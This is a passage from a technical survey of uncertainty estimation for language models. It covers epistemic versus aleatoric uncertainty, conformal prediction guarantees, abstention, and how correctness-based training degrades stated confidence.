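$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

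The expected entropy is the uncertainty that the models have individually. The mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ measures how much they disagree. With two models and two possible answers, the same total can split in very different ways:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
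| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

If both models had learned that the Civil War had two main factions, they should resemble the top row. If each had settled on a different year for the battle, they would resemble the bottom row. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) applies the same formula to each next token, using an ensemble of language models.

The split is meaningful only if every model fits the training data well but the models can differ where the data leave a question open. In Bayesian terms, the models should be draws from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, so the average $\bar p$ equals $p_\theta$ and the mutual information is zero for every question. All uncertainty then counts as aleatoric under the formula.

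### Substitutes for many trained models

A deep ensemble trains several complete networks, which takes too much compute for most language models. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) instead trains several LoRA adapters for one pretrained model. The ensemble members share the pretrained weights, so they may also share the pretrained model's misconceptions, which mutual information would not detect.

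Other methods approximate the posterior around one trained model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes two that work on the adapter weights. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the weights after fine-tuning, and BLoB learns a distribution over them during training. Most such methods then reduce the resulting models to an average or a disagreement score. The paper's own method keeps the models as a set and decides based on whether they agree.

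Adding noise to the weights, as *TokUR* (2025) does, avoids training altogether. The method restricts the noise to a few directions and treats the altered weights as an approximate posterior. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid even the repeated runs. For small weight changes with covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of a predicted probability $p$ is approximately

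$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \nabla p^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla p \approx \sigma^2\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2$$

The last step assumes that every weight varies independently and by the same amount $\sigma$. With this assumption, the calculation needs little computation and no training data, but it ignores that training constrains some weights much more tightly than others. A true posterior would include that information.

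When a commercial model's weights are hidden, researchers can still vary the prompt. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* takes a weighted average of the model's output probabilities across differently worded instructions with the same meaning. *Textual Bayes* (2025) searches for prompts with a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, in which a language model proposes a new version and a probabilistic rule determines whether to keep it. It is less clear what kind of uncertainty these methods measure. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* presents its result as model uncertainty, but Ou and colleagues list it under input uncertainty. Sensitivity to wording does not reliably indicate missing knowledge, because a model can be sensitive to wording on a topic it knows well and can repeat a misconception under every wording.

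Comparing a small model with a larger one can also show whether the small one is missing knowledge. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* labels tokens by comparing the entropies of the two models. If the small model is uncertain and the large one is not, the missing information was probably learnable. The paper uses these labels to train probes on the small model's activations, so the large model is needed only during training. Facts that neither model has learned would still look unknowable.

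Even with a real ensemble, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on the formula. If one model assigns an answer a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.6, the mutual information is 0.06 nats. A version based on zero-one loss, which uses only each model's most likely answer, gives zero because that answer is the same for both models. In tests on image classifiers, *probly* (2026) found that the choice of formula changed which method appeared to measure epistemic uncertainty best.

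### Varying the question

Clarification methods keep the model fixed and vary the question. They generate several more specific versions of the question, sample answers to each, and group all the answers by meaning. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calculates the total entropy of the pooled answers. It treats the entropy within each clarification, averaged across clarifications, as epistemic uncertainty and the remainder as aleatoric.

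Suppose the question is "Which country won the World Cup in 2019?" and one clarification specifies rugby and the other cricket. A model that has learned both results always answers South Africa for rugby and England for cricket. Its pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric because the answers don't vary within either sport. If a model instead picks between the two countries at random for each sport, the pooled entropy is the same, but all of it is epistemic.

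This reverses the interpretation used for ensembles, where the members' average entropy is aleatoric and their disagreement is epistemic. The reversal makes sense because the two methods vary different things, but their figures for "epistemic uncertainty" are not interchangeable.

The calculation also assumes that the clarifications remove the ambiguity. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* acknowledges that a generated clarification may remove only part of it, and the rest then counts as missing knowledge. The question about Civil War factions is a harder case because it is already clear. Rewording it would leave both answers valid, and the method would wrongly count the variation between them as missing knowledge.

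### Why entropy works only for questions with one answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study this harder case, in which several answers remain valid however precisely someone words the question. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ with a true distribution $p^*$ over the valid answers:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

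Under this definition, epistemic uncertainty is the model's actual error, so calculating it requires knowing the true distribution $p^*$. In the factions example, if $p^*$ also assigns 0.5 to each answer, the KL divergence is zero. In the battle example, $p^*$ assigns a probability of 1 to one year, so the divergence is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ nats.

When a question has only one right answer $y^*$, the model's epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't assign much to any one answer, including the right one.

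Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. The model puts most of its probability on one answer, which may be wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't make such errors often. Suppose its average loss is 0.3 nats and its top answer has a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions. Each confident error has a loss of at least $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$ nats, so the theorem implies that at least 87% of those confident answers are right. This helps explain why entropy does well on ordinary trivia benchmarks.

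When a question has several valid answers, neither guarantee holds. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone can measure epistemic uncertainty in this setting. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might equal $p$, so the epistemic uncertainty would be zero. The true distribution might instead put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $p$. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$ under $p$, so the epistemic uncertainty would be at least $\ln K$. Since $p$ is the same in both cases, so is any score calculated from it.

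Ensembles have a related problem. If three models each put all their probability on a different answer, their mutual information is as high as it can be. But if the three answers are equally valid, the average of the models matches the true distribution exactly and has no epistemic uncertainty. This only partly undermines mutual information as a measure, because it still correctly indicates that each model on its own is badly wrong about the distribution.

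### Tests with known answer distributions

To test estimators against this definition, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They built two datasets from existing collections, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They estimated $p^*$ by counting how often each valid answer appears in English Wikipedia together with keywords from the question. They used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. For a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times. Counts from two other text collections produced similar distributions.

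The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, with TriviaQA as the single-answer comparison. They measured how often an estimator ranks two questions in the same order as their true epistemic uncertainty, so a score of 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the six models. For mutual information, the three base models formed one ensemble and the three instruction-tuned models formed another.

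| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

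Mutual information was the most consistent estimator on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. Iterative prompting, which tests how easily misleading text in the prompt sways a model, did little better, although it was designed for questions with several answers. The paper describes the results as "near-random", which is fair for MAQA\* but too strong for semantic entropy's best scores on AmbigQA\*. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original version of MAQA\*, had also found a larger drop in performance on its multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA. It suggested that most AmbigQA questions, though ambiguous, still call for a single answer.

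The estimators performed worse as the entropy of $p^*$ rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many of them ranked epistemic uncertainty in reverse. The definition helps explain this. Suppose a model answers the fire-triangle question with heat 98% of the time, and with fuel and oxygen 1% each. All its answers are right and its entropy is low, but its epistemic uncertainty is 1.9 nats because its probabilities are far from the Wikipedia counts. A model that gave 15% probability to the only right answer to a trivia question would get the same score.

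The results therefore show that the estimators can't tell whether a model has learned the distribution of valid answers. The estimators may still be able to identify wrong answers, which is what most users want them to do. The counts are also an imperfect standard. In another example from the paper, Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna in connection with the princesses in *Frozen*, but both answers are equally correct. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would converge to such frequencies with unlimited data.

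### Tests by source of uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) uses a test closer to what users need, because it accepts any valid answer. The researchers rewrote questions from MAQA into 539 sets of three. One version has a single right answer, one asks for any of several right answers, and one leaves out context needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the versions and people checked them. Keeping the topic and format similar within each set makes it easier to attribute differences to the source of uncertainty.

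The researchers tested sixteen methods on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They scored each method by its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects up to 75% of them, starting with the most uncertain. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for random rejection. The table gives averages over the five models for selected methods.

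| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every method did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. The two best on single-answer questions, Semantic Density and verbalised confidence, lost the most when several answers were right. Rankings on ordinary trivia questions are therefore a poor guide to which method will work on mixed ones. Most scores still stayed around 0.4, well above random rejection. Ambiguity reduces these methods' ability to detect errors much less than it reduces their ability to measure epistemic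 uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it.

According to Goloburda and colleagues, questions with several right answers and vague questions cause opposite failures. A likely reason is that a model asked to "Name an animal that lives in the desert" may give a different right answer each time, which looks like uncertainty. When asked a vague question, it may choose one interpretation without saying so and give the same answer every time, which looks like confidence.

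How vague questions are scored complicates the comparison. A request for clarification counts as correct, and a specific answer as wrong. A method's stated aim is to assign high uncertainty to every vague question, but this would lower its score when the model has asked for clarification. The problem is small if models seldom ask, but would grow if they asked more often.

### Whether two categories are enough

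Researchers disagree about whether to keep dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. One reason is that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet a user can remove the ambiguity in the World Cup question with one word. Goloburda and colleagues make this objection, citing Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) among others. They add that several valid answers to a clear question reflect real diversity, not noise. They therefore treat missing knowledge, multiple valid answers and underspecified questions as separate sources of uncertainty. In their view, a system should abstain or search when it lacks knowledge, give any valid answer when there are several, and ask the user when the question is underspecified.

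Ou and colleagues also consider the two-way split too crude, but they divide uncertainty by where it enters the computation: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding procedure. This helps an engineer decide what to vary in an experiment, but it is less useful for deciding how to respond, because the sources overlap. Uncertainty in the input or the parameters also changes the token probabilities, so a spread in those probabilities doesn't show whether to search for facts or ask the user what they meant.

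Tomov and colleagues keep the two categories but exclude questions that a clarification could resolve. This makes "irreducible" accurate but leaves out many questions that people ask. They also assume that the model can represent the true distribution. Otherwise, part of its error would remain no matter how much data it was trained on, and that error would fit neither category well.

The distinction between missing knowledge and several valid answers matters under all these schemes, and a single model could in principle learn it from suitable training data. Tomov and colleagues point to methods that train models on joint distributions, including one by Johnson and colleagues (2024) that predicts pairs of answers. Suppose two well-informed people independently answer each question, and a model learns to predict both replies. For the battle, both people would give the same year, so a model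 that assigned a probability of 0.5 to each of two years would still predict that the replies match. Seeing one reply would raise its probability for that year from 0.5 to 1. For the Civil War factions, one person's choice doesn't help predict the other's, so the probability would stay at 0.5. The mutual information between the two replies is therefore 0.69 nats for the battle and zero for the factions, although the entropy of a single reply is the same in both cases. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because the model predicts the joint distribution of two answers rather than the distribution of one. The main obstacle is that ordinary training text rarely contains two independent answers to the same question.

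## Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

Even when a score ranks answers well, a system needs a threshold for deciding when to give an answer. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to set this threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any model and any score, and requires no retraining. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo review 106 studies that apply it to language models, all from 2023 or later.

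### Split conformal prediction step by step

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps its labelled calibration data separate from the model's training data. On multiple-choice questions it works as follows.

1. **Choose a score.** A nonconformity score $s(x,y)$ is higher the worse answer $y$ seems to fit question $x$. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
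2. **Score the calibration data.** Compute the score of the right answer to each of $n$ labelled questions.
3. **Set the threshold.** Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$.
4. **Apply it.** For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$. These answers form the prediction set $C(x)$.

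With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose this score is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the four options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that one. Larger sets therefore indicate more uncertainty.

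The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee from conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but questions from last year and this year may not be if users now ask about different things.

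The proof assumes that the 99 calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, so the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score falls within the threshold if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90% if there are no ties. The model doesn't have to be accurate, nor its probabilities calibrated, but the method does need enough calibration data. With eight calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer.

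The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. For independent data without ties, the coverage from a single set of 99 examples has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a developer who calibrates once could easily get 87% or 93%.

### Sampling until the set contains a good answer

An open question has too many possible answers to score them all, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling. The model writes one candidate at a time, and the procedure discards it if its probability is too low or if it is too similar to a candidate already in the set. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or the model has written 20 candidates.

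The method of Quach and colleagues requires three thresholds, so the simple ranking argument no longer works. For each combination of thresholds, they test the hypothesis that more than a share $\epsilon$ of the resulting sets contain no acceptable answer, and they use only combinations for which they can reject it on the calibration data. With 100 calibration questions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% significance level, a single combination passes if it has at most four failures. If the true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.4% of the time. Testing many combinations requires a correction for multiple tests.

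The result is a stronger kind of guarantee:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\Pr\bigl(C(X)\text{ contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration data}\bigr) \ge 1-\epsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set to $\delta$. This requires a stricter threshold than split conformal prediction, which would allow nine failures among 99 examples.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, using the candidates' probabilities to decide when to stop sampling produced sets that were, averaged over error levels, less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of samples.

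More sampling doesn't help if the model never writes a good answer. If 20 samples contain no acceptable answer for 15% of questions, no thresholds can bring the failure rate down to 10%. Even when the guarantee holds, the user still has to work out which candidate is acceptable, and "acceptable" means only that a candidate passed the chosen check. For news summaries, a candidate passed if its wording overlapped enough with a human summary.

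### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns one answer instead of a set. GPT-4 splits its answer into separate claims, and the method scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five further answers also contain it. The method deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new answer.

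The calibration data are answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. Suppose five claims have scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the one with a score of 3 is false. The threshold must be above 3, so it also removes the two true claims with lower scores. The method then takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these per-answer thresholds and applies it to new answers. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the claims that remain in a new answer are true.

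This is still conformal prediction, but the set is implicit: it contains every statement that implies the text. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes every statement that names a specific place in Kentucky as his birthplace. Deleting details from the text enlarges the set until it probably contains the truth.

The proof assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims, so the guarantee does not cover any errors GPT-4 makes when merging. Mohri and Hashimoto also had only 50 annotated answers per dataset, which they repeatedly split in half for calibration and testing. The share of fully correct answers was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points.

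### Abstaining under a bound on wrong answers

In many applications, the simplest response to doubt is to decline the question. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have Gemini Pro give its greedy answer only if enough of ten further samples match it. Gemini Pro also judges which samples match. With a threshold of $\lambda$ matches, let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. The method chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

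$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. When the loss counts wrong answers, the method keeps their expected share on new questions to at most $\alpha$. With $n = 99$ calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, it allows at most nine wrong answers on the calibration data.

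The bound applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system abstains on half of the questions, a bound of 10% allows up to 20% of the answers it gives to be wrong. The method can't simply bound the error rate among the answers given, because raising the threshold can remove a correct answer and so increase that rate.

The difference shows up in the results for Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and with 3,200 calibration examples, the version that used an expected number of matches abstained on 11.7% of questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. A version that used the answer's log-probability abstained on 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. That met the bound of 10% of all questions, but about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. With only 15 calibration examples,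 the formula allows no errors among them, and the versions based on matches abstained on 50% to 58% of questions.

The labels add further uncertainty because Gemini Pro also judged whether answers agreed with the references. A check on 100 hand-labelled examples guaranteed only that the measured error rate was at most five percentage points too low, so a nominal bound of 10% allows a true error rate of up to 15%.

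### How much the guarantees cost

The share of claims that must be deleted to meet a guarantee depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the score identifies its errors. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, deleted claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. When they scored each claim by how often it recurs, they kept an average of only 24% of the claims under a 90% guarantee. With a learned combination of four scores, they kept 39%. The table compares these results with those for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

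| Method and task | Model | Target or improvement | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting claims, biographies | GPT-4 | Fully correct answers rise from about 25% to 80% | About half of the claims |
| Deleting claims, Natural Questions | GPT-4 | Fully correct answers rise from 78% to 93% | About a quarter of the claims |
| Deleting claims, competition mathematics | GPT-4 | Fully correct answers rise from about 75% to 90% | About a tenth of the claims |
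| Deleting claims, medical questions, recurrence score | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% of answers fully correct | 76% of the claims |
| Deleting claims, medical questions, combined score | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% of answers fully correct | 61% of the claims |
| Abstaining, Temporal Sequences, matching samples | Gemini Pro | At most 10% of questions answered wrongly | About 12% of the answers |
| Abstaining, Temporal Sequences, log-probability | Gemini Pro | At most 10% of questions answered wrongly | About 22% of the answers |

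The results in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and definitions of error differ. In the first five rows, for example, an answer with nineteen true claims and one false claim counts as a failure.

Cherian and colleagues also reverse the usual arrangement by fixing how much text to keep and letting the guarantee vary. When they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each medical answer, the stated probability that an answer contained no false claims ranged from 50% to 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required removing almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay. These probabilities were well calibrated in their tests, but a reader still has to decide whether 63% is high enough for a medical question.

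### Averages that hide weak groups

A system can meet its target on average and still fail badly for some users. Suppose 90% of questions concern well-known people and have an error rate of 5%, while the rest concern obscure people and have an error rate of 55%. The overall error rate is 10%, so a guarantee of at most 10% error still holds. Prediction sets with just one answer are also a subgroup, so 90% coverage overall does not guarantee that they are right 90% of the time.

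Cherian and colleagues studied biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of views a person's page received. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual question only if its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

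They therefore guarantee the error rate for groups that the developer defines in advance. A regression predicts a suitable threshold from features of the question and the answer, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{output is acceptable}] - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr] = 0$$

for every function $f$ in a chosen class. If $f$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this equation requires a success rate of exactly $1-\alpha$ within the group. If the class contains only constants, it gives the ordinary average guarantee.

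On the biographies, this kept the error rate close to the target whatever the person's popularity, by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. The test was lenient. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores identified errors poorly. Small groups are also difficult, such as pages with fewer than 100 views in a month, which made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration examples.

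Developers may not know which groups are relevant or how common each will be. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to and adjusts the threshold to match. On synthetic data, this improved coverage where the standard method missed its target. On the language task, both methods came close to the target, though the standard method's results varied more, so there is only weak evidence that the adjustment is necessary for language models.

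### Changes in the questions or the model

Calibrating on one kind of question gives little assurance about another. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim deletion in systems that give the model reference texts, using newer open models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss. They found that the guarantee failed when they changed the data or added distracting material. Systems that ground answers in documents therefore still need calibration data that closely match real use.

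When only the mix of questions changes, weighting the calibration examples can help. Suppose 20% of the calibration questions concern cardiology, but 50% of users' questions do. Each cardiology example then gets a weight of 2.5 ($0.5/0.2$), the remaining examples each get a weight of 0.625 ($0.5/0.8$), and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates such weights from embeddings of the prompts. On MMLU, its method came closer to the intended coverage than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed. But weighting can't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration data or correct for a model that has become less accurate on the same questions.

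Changing the model's settings can also invalidate the threshold. In the multiple-choice example, an option needed a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. Halving the temperature would change the probabilities of the first two options from 0.70 and 0.20 to about 0.92 and 0.07. The second option would drop out of the set, even though the question and the model's weights were the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examined changes in temperature and in quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It tested eight models on four benchmarks in twelve configurations. Coverage measured under the calibration settings could be substantially higher than users would get after a change, and the gap varied between models and datasets. A company that calibrates a full-precision model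 and then deploys a compressed version should therefore calibrate again.

### Valid guarantees with useless output

The conformal guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the system would have to delete nearly every claim, since a false claim would be as likely to have a high score as a true one. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the usual measure of factuality. If 60% of answers are empty and a quarter of the rest contain an error, the measured factuality is 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are fully correct.

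Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers are not empty, how many of those are correct, and whether an answer still contains enough information to resolve the question. They found that high factuality targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. Newer models still have this problem, which Mohri and Hashimoto recognised as a possibility in 2024.

Better scores reduce the loss, and they need not take much computation. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, small entailment models that compare a claim with the reference text did at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Ashby and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that methods that don't use token probabilities tended to have smaller prediction sets and coverage closer to the target than methods that do. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues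 likewise found that counting matches did better than log-probability on the long answers of Temporal Sequences, but the two did about equally well on TriviaQA's short answers.

Conformal calibration can't separate errors from correct answers that have the same score. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 9% of questions wrongly after the consistency check. The check has only two outcomes, so it can't distinguish these errors from the correct answers that also passed. If a developer used it as the score and required an error rate of at most 5%, conformal calibration would have to make the model abstain on every question.

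Filtering also can't add information that the original answer lacked. A good reference text, supplied before the model answers, can make the answer more informative. With the relevant Wikipedia page, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people that were about as informative as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues assumed that the search had found the right page, but a real system's search may not find it.

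### Guarantees for reasoning

Deleting claims is riskier in a mathematical solution than in a biography, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the system removes the second step of a proof, the third may be true but no longer follow from the steps before it. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a 2025 method called coherent factuality, which applies conformal prediction to the dependencies between claims, so that the claims it keeps form a logically connected argument.

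*Pause and Reflect* addresses systems that sample many complete chains of thought and combine their final answers, for example by majority vote. Its method calibrates the reliability of the combined answer. A guarantee for each chain would not determine that reliability, since several chains may share an error.

*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the sampling approach of Quach and colleagues. The method adds candidates to a set until the set contains, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a correct answer with valid reasoning. During calibration, a correct answer with invalid reasoning counts as a failure. Reasoning counts as valid if the chosen judge accepts it. The guarantee doesn't cover faithfulness, because a correct answer with valid reasoning counts as a success even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

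## Training models to state their confidence and to abstain

In conformal prediction, a program outside the model decides whether to answer. Developers can instead train the model to state a reliable confidence, or to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. This would help chat service users, because they see only the text.

### Asking a model for its confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model to add a percentage confidence to its answer. Alternatively, a program can read P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked about a proposed answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used P(True) in 2022. According to the summary in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), this probability became better calibrated as models grew, given the right prompt. The 2022 work predates today's reasoning models.

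Asking reasoning models for a number gives much worse results. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B give a confidence score from 1 to 100 with each answer. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified, it got only 6.6% right, and its scores had an ECE of 0.661. On TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, the ECE was 0.178. It also gave a usable score with only 72% of its answers on an open version of Natural Questions.

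### What uncertainty phrases convey

Chatbots, like people, usually express doubt in words. A phrase such as "I think" could be informative even if a model uses it differently from people, as long as the model uses it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency.

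For every sentence in an answer, the researchers sampled further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. If three of ten contradict it, the model's internal confidence in the sentence is 0.7. A phrase's typical confidence, for one model and one dataset, is the average internal confidence of all sentences that contain it.

Within a dataset, this average predicted the confidence of new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The typical confidence also differed little between phrases, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean, although the confidence in single sentences ranged from about 0 to 1. This makes the low errors of some models less impressive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the smallest error across datasets,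 but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, which leaves little room for error.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order on every dataset. Much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers had counted as a separate phrase. Excluding those sentences lowered the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27, though it barely changed the correlation for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from which hedge it is.

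Like semantic entropy, this test measures only consistency between samples, so the results don't show whether hedged claims are more often wrong.

Liu and Cohan cite earlier studies in which uncertainty phrases helped people judge a model's credibility and made teams of people and AI more accurate. These benefits depend on readers knowing what a phrase means. For most of the 13 models, the same phrase stood for higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. "I think" would therefore express more confidence in an easy subject than in a hard one, and a reader who needs help with the subject would struggle to tell how much confidence is meant. One training method, LACIE, accounts for the reader by pairing the model with a listener and making the reward depend on how confident the listener infers the model to be.

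### How training on correctness damages calibration

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a response earns 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the confidence the model states.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards the model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The ECE equals the error rate, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%.

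Training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 because it raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Calibration error on the training task can therefore fall while the stated confidence loses the little information it had.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. Training Qwen3-8B on correctness raised its average confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 0.88 to 0.98. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy again rose substantially and the average ECE of the model's verbalised confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but the average AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. The researchers emphasise another measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Some of its values are higher than the ECE, which is impossible under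 their formula, so those values are hard to interpret.

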